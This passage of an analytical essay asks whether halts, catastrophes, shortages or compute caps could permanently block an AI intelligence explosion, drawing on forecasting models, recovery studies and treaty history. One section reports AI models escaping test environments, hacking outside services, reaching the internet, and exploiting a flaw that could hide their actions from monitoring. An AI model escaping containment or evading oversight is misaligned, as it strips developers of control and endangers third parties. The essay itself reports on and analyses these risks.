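By a six-month lead, people mean that the follower would cover 100 units in six months at its initial speed. But the follower slows down as it catches up because there is less left to copy. It covers the first 50 units in just under four months and the rest in just over eight, so catching up takes about 12 months. A follower that relied only on its own research would not slow down in this way.

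Gan takes both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that offered them as judgements, and calls the calibration illustrative. The model uses these two numbers to estimate how much the follower copies. In the full version, where research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. This share is sensitive to the inputs. In the simple version, with the catch-up time held at 12 months, it is 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead. It is therefore reasonable to expect a halted leader to stay ahead for longer than its nominal lead if its rival copies heavily, but how much longer is guesswork. If Scher and colleagues' six months is simply the size of the American lead, the same reasoning suggests that America would stay ahead for more than six months after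 halting.

Gan also calculates how much time the leader could gain by hindering the follower. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance by protecting algorithms better, extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5. These delays of 2.9 and 1.5 months are far shorter than the decades or centuries that a lasting block would need.

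A halt by the leader alone can delay an intelligence explosion for longer than a follower takes to catch up, because the follower must then make further progress through its own research. In Gan's scenario, a leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader halts permanently at the start of this period, the follower catches up at month 12 and then has nobody left to copy. Gan's published parameters imply that the follower would reach the end of the period on its own at about month 48, two and a half years later than the leader would have at full speed.

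A leader that slows down without stopping does about as well. Gan calculates that a leader spending only 0.85 per cent of its computing power on research can stay just ahead of the follower and finish at about month 47. Both dates assume that computing power keeps doubling every six months, and they are no more certain than the rest of the calibration. In the model, though, the leader alone cannot block an intelligence explosion permanently, because the follower's research never stops.

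### Why a leader may not stop at all

A government that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason not to halt AI development. Chalmers recalls in a footnote that he discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They considered whether the US military or another branch of government might try to prevent the creation of AI or AI+. The consensus was that the government would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power would get there first. Chalmers notes that by this reasoning the US government would see Chinese AI+ as far more dangerous than its own, and that one might even expect an arms race.

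One informal discussion is poor evidence of what a government would do, but the reasoning is persuasive. It only counts against stopping alone, since a rival that has also stopped does not take the lead. It also ignores the length of the halt. In Gan's scenario, the leader can stop for nearly 12 months and still be ahead when it restarts, so a short pause need not give up the lead. But if the halt is meant to be permanent, the cadets and staff were right that somebody else would eventually reach an intelligence explosion unless somebody stopped them.

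### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A halt can be limited even inside a single company, as two pauses at OpenAI show. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the first followed an incident in July in which the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that smaller training runs and evaluations continued in the meantime.

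OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Six days later it released GPT-6 Astra, whose training it had partly paused. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips.

The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models altogether. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

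OpenAI meant both pauses to be temporary. It wanted to repair its safeguards, and it resumed when it judged them repaired. The pauses' short length is therefore little evidence of how long a company could hold out if it wanted to stop for good. The pauses are better evidence of how narrow a real pause can be. In the summer, OpenAI was worried enough to suspend some of its most important work, but it kept other parts of its research going, and neither pause bound any of its competitors. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that bears such costs alone has a reason to keep a pause short.

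### Actors who do not exist yet

The set of actors able to build advanced AI changes over time. A country too poor to try today may be rich enough in 30 years, and a company founded later won't have signed today's agreements. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer the world waits to agree on a halt, the more likely it is that AI chips will have spread and that the few bottlenecks in their supply will have eased.

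Their own proposal gives an idea of how many actors a halt might have to cover. It would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside monitored facilities. In 2025 such a cluster cost about half a million dollars, which many companies and universities can afford. Leading developers use thousands of these chips, so the limit leaves a wide margin. But the margin narrows as better algorithms get more out of each chip, and each actor this lets in adds its own hazard to the total.

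AI systems may also join the list of actors. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, made only modest use of agents that write code on their own. By mid-August, the median researcher used them daily, costing more than $600 a day. Agents that work under a researcher's direction are not separate actors in the hazard sum, because stopping the researcher stops them. They would become separate actors if they could pursue AI research against the wishes of the people in charge.

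Some of OpenAI's systems have already acted outside their limits, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Before ending its September pause, the company also set teams of agents to test its defences. The Tribune reports that the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found another flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

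An AI system that escaped from a test environment would still need thousands of chips and a lot of time to build a more capable successor with present methods. If it couldn't get the chips, it would be no more able to cause an intelligence explosion than a company that lacked them.

### A single willing AI+

Chalmers argues that a single willing AI+ does not necessarily make an explosion inevitable, because earlier AI+ systems might control it. He adds that the outcome depends on the motives and capacities of future systems, which are hard to predict.

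Chalmers's answer would give a permanent block only under demanding conditions. The earlier AI+ systems would have to be unwilling or unable to build successors themselves, and they would have to find and restrain every later system that was willing, for as long as anybody could create new ones. Human governments face the same requirement under a ban, except that here AI systems would both enforce the restriction and be subject to it.

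Chalmers suggests designing early AI and AI+ systems with a strong aversion to creating further systems, so that people can study each generation before they allow the next. He offers this as a way to slow an explosion, and calls it "very far from foolproof".

If an aversion to building successors worked, the number of machines would matter less than it first seems. A thousand copies of one system share a design and have much the same motives, so the risks they pose are not independent. If the aversion is reliable in one copy, it is probably reliable in the others, and circumstances that expose a flaw in one may expose it in hundreds. Systems from different developers are more nearly independent, so their risks come closer to adding up. A developer that had made its own systems unwilling to build successors would still depend on every other developer having done the same.

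## How long could a catastrophe or a shortage hold?

A catastrophe could permanently block an intelligence explosion if it killed everyone, or if the survivors' descendants never managed to make computers again. A shortage could do so only if nothing ever replaced the missing resource. In every other case the explosion becomes possible again, perhaps within a couple of decades if the damage is local, and perhaps after several thousand years if people have to start again as hunter-gatherers.

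How long a catastrophe would delay an intelligence explosion depends on the state in which it leaves people, not on how likely it is. Someone may think a world war almost certain and still expect it to delay AI by only 50 years. People may repair the damage, recover and collapse several times, or survive without ever industrialising again. They may also die out, which would block an intelligence explosion permanently unless machines carried on their work.

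### Bombed cities that grew back

The bombing of Japan in the Second World War shows how quickly people can repair enormous damage when the country around them survives. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) examines whether a huge but brief shock permanently changes where people live. American bombers targeted 66 Japanese cities, and the median city lost 50.9 per cent of its built-up area. About four-fifths of the 303 cities in the sample escaped almost untouched, so the study could compare them with the ruined ones. Luck partly determined which cities were hit. Nagasaki, for instance, suffered the second atomic bomb because cloud hid the intended target, Kokura.

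Davis and Weinstein measured each city's size by its share of the population and asked how much of the change between 1940 and 1947 had reversed by 1960. Wartime growth partly reflects older trends, so they used only the part predicted by deaths and destroyed buildings per head. In their regression, an estimate of 0 would mean that the damage was permanent, and −1 that it had vanished. They found −1.05, which means that the typical city had regained its relative size within about 15 years. When they allowed for growth before the war, the estimate was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so full recovery took a little less than 20 years. Government reconstruction spending explains little of this. In the four worst-hit cities, it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth that ranged from 55 to 96 per cent.

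In a follow-up study of eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities, Davis and Weinstein found that cities typically recovered even the specific industries they had before. If chipmaking behaves the same way, bombing a chipmaking district would not keep chipmakers away for long.

These results cover only part of what a global catastrophe would involve. A city's share of the population does not show how the whole country is doing, since the shares would stay the same if every city shrank by half. Deaths averaged only 1 per cent of the population in the cities that had any, and most of the people who had left were refugees who could return. Hiroshima is a harder test, because the bomb immediately killed more than a fifth of its people. It too returned to its pre-war growth trend, though somewhat more slowly than other cities, but it could draw on people, food and machinery from elsewhere.

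Recovery also depends on what happens after the destruction. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports a 2004 study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, which found that West German cities recovered from Allied bombing much as Japanese cities did, while East German cities did not follow the same pattern. The Allies had bombed cities on both sides of the later border, so the difference may be due more to the decades after the war than to the bombing.

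A catastrophe can block an intelligence explosion only for as long as it keeps every region from recovering, just as a ban has to restrain every government. According to A Happier World, a video channel that summarises the philosopher William MacAskill's work on collapse, the city of Rome did not surpass its ancient peak population until the 1930s, some 1,400 years after the western empire fell. By then Britain had been industrial for more than a century.

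### How few survivors are enough

This makes extinction through collapse harder than it may seem. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in an essay on whether the fall of civilisation would soon wipe out humanity, imagines a catastrophe that leaves 8 million people alive, about one in a thousand. Suppose they live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is

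0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99 per cent, it rises to 45 per cent, but it is hard to see why groups that large would be so likely to disappear.

The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez warns that it understates the danger if they aren't. Unlike a regional drought, an engineered disease or a worldwide harvest failure could kill people in every region at once. Taking such risks into account as best she can, she estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

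She also doubts that milder catastrophes would bring down industry everywhere. If a pandemic killed half of humanity but left buildings and power lines intact, she expects that at least some regions would keep their power, water and industrial farming going. She reports that some academics disagree, because global supply chains are efficient but fragile. *No Place to Hide* (2026), a review of how different regions would cope with global catastrophes, finds that a large industrial base acts as a buffer. For example, breweries and paper mills can switch to making food, and factories can make the spare parts that no longer arrive by ship. If even one such region kept its industry running, the world would not have to industrialise from scratch, and the delay to AI would be closer to decades than to millennia.

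### Starting again from hunting and gathering

If no region holds out, the length of the delay depends on how long recovery takes, and the only direct evidence on that comes from the distant past. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) used radiocarbon dates from 16 regions as a rough index of population over the past 30,000 years, since more dated remains from a period suggest that more people lived then. The paper identified 154 downturns, periods when the index was significantly below its expected growth path. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 lasted more than 500 years.

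A downturn in this sense can end before the population has recovered. In 86 per cent of cases the index was still below its starting level when the downturn ended, often because another downturn followed. Populations that had gone through frequent downturns withstood later ones better and recovered from them faster. Jehn (2024), a review of the research on recovery, points out that this is not entirely reassuring for the modern world, because industrial civilisation has had little experience of downturns.

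Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to the level of today's richest countries would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The estimate adds up three stages. Going from hunting and gathering to established farming takes around 2,000 years, judging by the archaeology of the Near East. Going from early farming to a complex pre-industrial society takes about 2,500 years, the typical growth period in 23 regional histories that Wand and Hoyer analysed. The last stage, to the level of today's richest countries, takes about 500 years, judging by how the share of people working in agriculture fell in Europe.

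China completed much of the last stage in 50 years, cutting the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent. Jehn does not expect survivors to match that, because China could borrow technology from countries that had already industrialised. He also stresses that the 5,000-year figure assumes good conditions. Our species has existed for roughly 200,000 years, and for most of that time nobody farmed.

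In a draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez treats an industrial revolution as a random event with a constant chance of occurring each year once people have taken up farming. She guesses that the average wait would be 10,000 years, or 90,000 on a pessimistic view. She supposes that leftover tools, machines and books would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster than the first industrialisation. She therefore estimates that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic one.

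She estimates from these times that humanity has a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovering. This is the chance that people would recover before dying out from natural causes, given a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 870,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, traces this risk figure to a 2019 study that inferred it from how long the genus *Homo* has survived, and treats it as an upper bound. He also cites a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the record of early humans doesn't reflect the fragility of modern civilisation. Scattered survivors would live more like early humans than we do, so the record may be a better guide to their risk than to ours, but they could also face a hotter climate and whatever weapons had caused the collapse.

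A larger problem with the 97 per cent is that the model gives industry a constant chance of returning each year. Industry is then certain to return if people live long enough, so only extinction can prevent it. This excludes a world in which people survive but can't industrialise, which is the kind of collapse that would block an intelligence explosion permanently.

When Rodriguez published her optimistic draft, more than two years after writing it, she warned that parts were probably substantially wrong and that she now considered stagnation somewhat more likely. Her main reason was climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

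### Could a second industrialisation fail?

Farming arose independently in several parts of the world soon after the last ice age, which suggests that people take it up readily in a suitable climate. Complex pre-industrial societies also arose independently, in China, Europe and the Americas. Industry arose once, in Britain, and spread from there, so it may have needed a rare combination of circumstances, such as cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention.

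Rodriguez replies that in a world already connected by trade, we would see only one industrial revolution however easy it was to start one, because the first would spread before a second could begin. Rome and Song-dynasty China may also have come close to industrializing. In the eleventh century, Chinese ironmakers greatly increased their output, and inventors built water-powered textile machinery. Historians still dispute whether either society would have gone further with better luck, and one industrial revolution is too little evidence to settle the question.

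A fuel shortage would be more likely to stop survivors from industrialising again if the collapse came later, after people had dug up more of the coal. A Happier World concludes that 80 million survivors would have an "incredibly hard time" industrialising if coal became hard to get. People have already burned much of the coal that was easy to reach and mined the richest metals, but coal isn't hard to get yet. Rodriguez notes that a single American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850, and that miners can reach this coal without particularly advanced technology. Charcoal could replace some of the coal where there is land to grow timber. Survivors would also find metal in cars, rails and girders, while the first industrialists had to smelt theirs from ore.

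Skills are surprisingly easy to lose. The inhabitants of the Torres Islands, in present-day Vanuatu, once forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were cut off for generations. Europeans mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures until 1824, even though they could have studied the Pantheon in Rome the whole time. Neither society had nearly as many books as we have today. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez counts some 80,000 of them in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper could last for centuries.

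Books are less help with skills that people learn by practice. Rodriguez accepts this for medicine and science but thinks the knowledge most useful for survival is easy to learn from books. Building AI takes skills well beyond those needed for survival. A society could have steam engines, antibiotics and radio and still be generations away from making an advanced chip, which depends on thousands of specialised suppliers and on engineers who learned from other engineers. Losing these skills would lengthen the delay, but people could develop them again, as the first chipmakers did without teachers.

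The political scientist Haydn Belfield studies the same question in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection on how past societies fell. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he says he concluded that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely but can't be ruled out. He thinks it is more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world. This matters for AI because a recovered society might have quite different views about whether to build it.

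### Collapse after collapse

A civilisation might recover and then destroy itself again before it reaches superintelligence. Suppose this keeps happening, and each cycle has a 20 per cent chance of producing an intelligence explosion before the next collapse. The chance that ten cycles all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89 per cent.

Ten cycles of 5,000 years each would take 50,000 years. At the natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would have only a 6 per cent chance of dying out in that time. With cycles of 33,000 years, Rodriguez's most pessimistic figure, the chance rises to almost a third. The wars or plagues that ended each cycle would add their own risk of extinction, which might well be larger than the natural risk.

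The 89 per cent figure depends on the chance of success staying the same from one cycle to the next. Rodriguez thinks there are enough natural resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less confident about many times. Suppose the chance starts at 20 per cent and halves with each collapse. The probability that no cycle ever succeeds is then about 65 per cent, because the chances shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. In that case, Bostrom's pattern of endless collapse and recovery could last. Running out of coal could lower the chance with each cycle, but a growing stock of books and scrap metal would help offset this.

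Uncertainty about the odds changes the result, even if the odds are the same in every cycle. Perhaps every industrial civilisation destroys itself before it can build superintelligence, for some reason nobody has understood, or perhaps each has a 40 per cent chance of building it. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the first cycle still has a 20 per cent chance of success. But each failure would be evidence that success is impossible, and the chance that at least one of ten cycles succeeds is only about 50 per cent, because in half of the cases further attempts are useless.

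### How shortages end

Shortages usually end because they raise prices, which makes it profitable to relieve them. If a war halves the supply of AI chips, their price rises until demand has also fallen by half. The high price then encourages people to use fewer chips for the same job, find substitutes, and build new factories.

The first of these effects makes a shortage less likely to stop AI, because the buyers who drop out are the ones who gain least from each chip. A company that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions will be among the last to stop buying. Unless a government rations the chips, the shortage may stop almost everyone except the company most likely to start an intelligence explosion.

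Substitutes are often worse and more expensive than the original, but they work. When petrol ran short in the two world wars, people in many European countries ran vehicles on gas, some of it from wood burners mounted on the roof. Prisoners of war who lacked the mineral crystals for a radio receiver used a rusty razor blade and a pencil instead. Rodriguez, who takes these examples from a book by the scientist Lewis Dartnell, also mentions sulphur. Miners have already taken most of it from easily reached volcanic deposits, but chemists can obtain it by heating pyrite, a common mineral.

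New supply takes longer, because a company needs several years to build and equip a plant for memory chips or the most advanced processors, and only a few companies know how. A shortage of either can therefore outlast several price rises. It can also end abruptly, because companies that respond to the same high prices finish their plants at about the same time. The worldwide chip shortage that began in 2020 had turned into a glut of memory chips by early 2023.

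AI developers may face a new shortage soon after the last one ends, because their demand grows as fast as they can pay for it. But even an endless series of shortages would not block an intelligence explosion permanently, because in each one developers would still get more chips than before, though fewer than they wanted. A permanent block would require supply to stop growing at a level too low for an explosion and stay there at any price. That would take either a government enforcing the limit or an obstacle that money can't overcome, such as running out of a material with no substitute.

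### The AI winters

AI research has survived two long shortages of money, known as AI winters. The first began in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that the field had failed to deliver what it promised, and British support for it shrank to a few universities. American military funders cut back at about the same time. Ten years later both governments were spending heavily again, Britain through the Alvey programme and the United States through its Strategic Computing Initiative, largely because Japan had announced a national project to build intelligent computers.

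The second winter began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. Military funders in the United States lost patience again, and Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals. This time money returned slowly. A turning point came in 2012, when a neural network won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Its designers had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games.

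Both winters ended for reasons we would expect from the persistence requirement. In the 1980s, one government that viewed AI differently was enough to bring the others back to AI. In the years before 2012, a few researchers kept working on neural networks with modest support, some of it from a Canadian institute. Meanwhile, the games industry paid for the chips they would need, so AI could become easier without anyone continuing to fund it.

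The two AI winters don't show that every funding shortage ends. Money came back because the methods eventually worked, and a field that kept failing might lose its funders for good. But the winters do show that a shortage, while it lasts, is poor evidence about the future. In 1990, someone could have cited almost two decades of disappointment as evidence that investors would never fund AI on a large scale.

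### A fixed limit on computing power

Even if supply stopped growing and nobody could ever use more than a certain amount of computation to train an AI system, the block could still fail, because better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Scher and colleagues propose a legal limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. They acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous and that the capability of models trained at a given scale "increases rapidly over time", so they would also restrict research on algorithms.

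Let *R* be the ratio between what superintelligence would need with today's algorithms and what the limit allows. If better algorithms divide the need by *r* every year, the gap closes after

*t* = ln *R* / ln *r*

years. For a thousandfold gap, which would put the need at 10²⁷ operations, and for a millionfold one, this gives the following times.

| Needs fall each year by a factor of | Thousandfold gap closes in | Millionfold gap closes in |
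|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 6 | 3.9 years | 7.7 years |
| 16 | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |

Making the limit a thousand times stricter only doubles the time it holds, because improvements in the algorithms compound. To hold for a century at the slowest of these rates, the limit would have to be about 10⁴⁸ times lower than the computation needed, which would allow far less than a single operation.

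The threefold rate is close to a published estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95 per cent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months. A thousandfold gap is about ten halvings, so it would close in 6.6 years on the central estimate, just over 4 at the fast end and nearly 12 at the slow end.

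A sixfold fall each year is slightly faster than the top of that range, and a 16-fold fall is far above it. Both rates are assumptions, but they are worth considering because the data end in 2023, before AI systems did much of the research. All three rates call for caution because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict the next word of a text. Nobody has measured how quickly the computation needed for superintelligence is falling, since nobody knows how to build it with any amount of computation.

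### When better algorithms stop helping

Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need chips, so a limit on computation would also slow the research that makes the limit less effective. If the limit halved the speed of progress, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1.7 a year instead of 3, and closing a thousandfold gap between the computation needed and the computation available would take 12.6 years instead of 6.3. Some improvements may also help only large models, so researchers limited to small experiments could not discover them.

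If progress in algorithms slows to a constant rate, however low, the limit on computation only delays superintelligence. The limit might last if progress keeps getting slower. Suppose the computation needed for superintelligence falls threefold in the first year, and the rate of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, then drops by 10 per cent every year. The total improvement would approach a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the thousandfold gap would close in a little over nine years. If the rate dropped by 20 per cent a year, the total improvement would approach only 3⁵, or 243, so superintelligence would always need at least four times as much computation as the limit allowed.

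Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how much AI research relies on large experiments, and on whether clever people or AI systems can make up for the lack of them. The evidence doesn't settle this. Developers' computing power grew very fast in the years that Ho and colleagues studied, so their estimate can't show what would have happened if it had stood still. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop raising capability until someone adds chips. In that case, a fixed limit would be much harder to overcome.

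Even then, the block would depend on developers keeping to the limit. In the example with 243, a single developer who obtained four times the permitted computation would get past the block.

A given capability may also require some minimum amount of computation, however efficient the algorithm. For human-level intelligence the minimum can't be very high, because the brain runs on about 20 watts. Estimates of how much computation a brain performs differ by factors of thousands, but a middling figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, a person would use roughly 10²⁴ operations in their first 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds), long enough to reach adulthood and finish their education. Scher and colleagues chose the same number as their limit. This estimate leaves out everything that evolution contributed to the brain's design, and nobody knows how to write an algorithm that learns as efficiently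 as the brain. Still, it suggests that no law of nature prevents human-level AI from being developed within that limit.

There is no similar example for superintelligence, so the minimum computation it requires could be far higher. If that minimum exceeded all the computation anyone could ever assemble, no superintelligence would ever exist, whatever happened to prices or supply. In Chalmers's terms, that would be a structural obstacle rather than a shortage.

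## Has any restraint on a technology lasted indefinitely?

No restraint on a technology has lasted long enough to show that it is permanent, and several of the best known have ended or been seriously breached. No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention in half a century, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it almost from the start. Japan restricted firearms for more than two centuries, until foreign warships arrived. Such cases help identify what makes restraint last, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it could last forever, since even fifty years without a failure is compatible with a substantial yearly risk of one.

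### How arms and environmental treaties end

Governments rarely write down what would make a restraint unnecessary. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys eight sets of arms-control and environmental agreements and finds that none specifies criteria for ending the whole agreement. The agreements mainly set out how a single state may leave.

| Treaty | Stated duration | Notice to leave | Who has left |
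|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until a party gives notice | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended it for all |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then extended without limit | 3 months | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
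| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | 1 year | Nobody |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, 1991 | 15 years | 6 months | Nobody; it expired in 2009 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | 1 year | United States, 2020 and 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 1 year | Nobody |

(Finke's appendix differs from the treaty texts in two places. It has Japan giving notice after 24 years, when the Washington treaty lasted less than 15, and it gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty a notice period of six months.)

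Japan's withdrawal ended the Washington Naval Treaty for all five parties. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy had agreed to cap their battleship fleets. Japan's cap was three-fifths of the American and British ones, which many Japanese officers resented. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed two years later, on the earliest date its terms allowed. Finke notes that by then several parties had broken it in spirit or outright.

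While it lasted, the treaty also pushed the competition into other types of ship. Navies built large cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit. The United States and Japan built aircraft carriers from unfinished warships they would otherwise have had to scrap, and carriers displaced the battleship in the next war. Finke expects a cap on the computing power used to train AI to have a similar effect, because better data and algorithms would keep AI advancing under the cap.

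The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date and lasted 30 years. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up almost all defences against each other's long-range missiles, so that neither could strike first and hope to escape retaliation. Either could leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) quotes the lawyer Abram Chayes as saying that, in practice, the withdrawing party alone decided whether such events had occurred.

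The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty stopped his country from developing protection against terrorists and "rogue" states. None of them had signed it, and the Soviet Union no longer existed. The restraint ended because circumstances changed and one party no longer thought the treaty worth keeping, rather than because anyone cheated.

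The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties, and none has ever withdrawn. Withdrawing would have required the Soviet Union to give the other parties three months' notice. Instead it stayed in and violated the convention secretly, enlarging its weapons programme at about the time it joined. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force. Violations are hard to detect because the convention has no inspectorate and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine factory.

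The Montreal Protocol is a better example of lasting restraint. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that destroy the ozone layer, and nearly every country has ratified it. Reported production of one of these gases, CFC-11, had fallen almost to zero by 2010, but in 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported that emissions of it had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other scientists traced about half of the increase, or somewhat more, to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back.

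The Montreal Protocol could succeed despite some violations, because a few years of illegal CFC production delay the recovery of the ozone layer only a little. A single hidden project would defeat a ban on AI if it reached an intelligence explosion before anyone found it.

### Restraint that did not rest mainly on treaties

Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers for the country's civil wars. The Tokugawa family, which won those wars and ruled from the early 1600s, restricted gunmaking, and Japan's military firearms hardly changed for more than two centuries. When American warships arrived in 1853, many Japanese soldiers still carried matchlocks, a type of gun European armies had abandoned around 1700.

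Historians have found that Japanese villagers kept many guns, largely to protect their crops from wild boar, so the popular story that Japan "gave up the gun" goes too far. Japan mostly gave up the race to improve guns, which makes its case a closer parallel to a halt in AI development than a complete renunciation would be.

This restraint also had unusually favourable conditions. Japan was at peace, its government had little reason to want its rivals better armed, and no foreign power seriously threatened it. Japan's restraint did not bind gunmakers in Europe or America. Once Western ships appeared, the Japanese started buying and copying modern weapons, and within 15 years they were fighting a civil war with imported rifles. The restraint lasted only as long as the outside world left Japan alone. A worldwide halt would have no outside world to end it, but it would have to hold in every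 country rather than just one.

Restraints on human cloning have held better so far. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and many countries soon banned the cloning of people. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration. Nearly 30 years after Dolly, nobody has produced a verified human clone, although a Chinese team cloned monkeys in 2018.

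But it is not clear how much the bans have done to prevent human cloning, because a restraint is easier to keep when hardly anyone wants what it forbids. Cloning is unreliable (Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts), and a failed attempt could produce a dead or badly disabled child. Most people who want children have better options, and armies don't need clones.

Scientists broke the restraint on editing the genes of future children much sooner. The gene-editing tool CRISPR became available in 2012. At an international summit in December 2015, leading researchers declared that it would be irresponsible to use such editing to start a pregnancy until they had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. Less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese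 guidelines already forbade this, and investigators found that he had forged his ethical approval. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Most researchers condemned He Jiankui, and China tightened its laws. The restraint arguably survived as a professional norm, but it did not stop everyone. He broke it with a small team six years after the tool was invented. To meet the persistence requirement, a restraint has to stop everyone indefinitely.

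### Temptations that people have resisted

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, is more optimistic. She thinks people turn down valuable technologies more often than talk of inevitability suggests. Her possible examples include geoengineering, nanotechnology and the genetic engineering of humans. AI Impacts collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies if an actor passed up substantial value because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect that actor. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reports that Jeffrey Heninger has completed studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

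Some of the benefits forgone are very large. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere could stop or reverse global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and that the world would gain roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No large country does it, mainly because too little research exists to show that the risks are small, and opposition from most climate scientists and some environmental groups blocks that research. AI Impacts also estimates that forgoing challenge trials during the Covid-19 pandemic lost 100,000 to a million lives and trillions of dollars.

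These cases count against the claim that someone will always build whatever is valuable enough. They also suggest that restraint can work well at an early stage. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that it is much easier to prevent innovation than to stop a technology from spreading once the designs and skills exist and everyone can see the benefits. By this argument, it should be easier to stop people from inventing superintelligence than to make them give it up.

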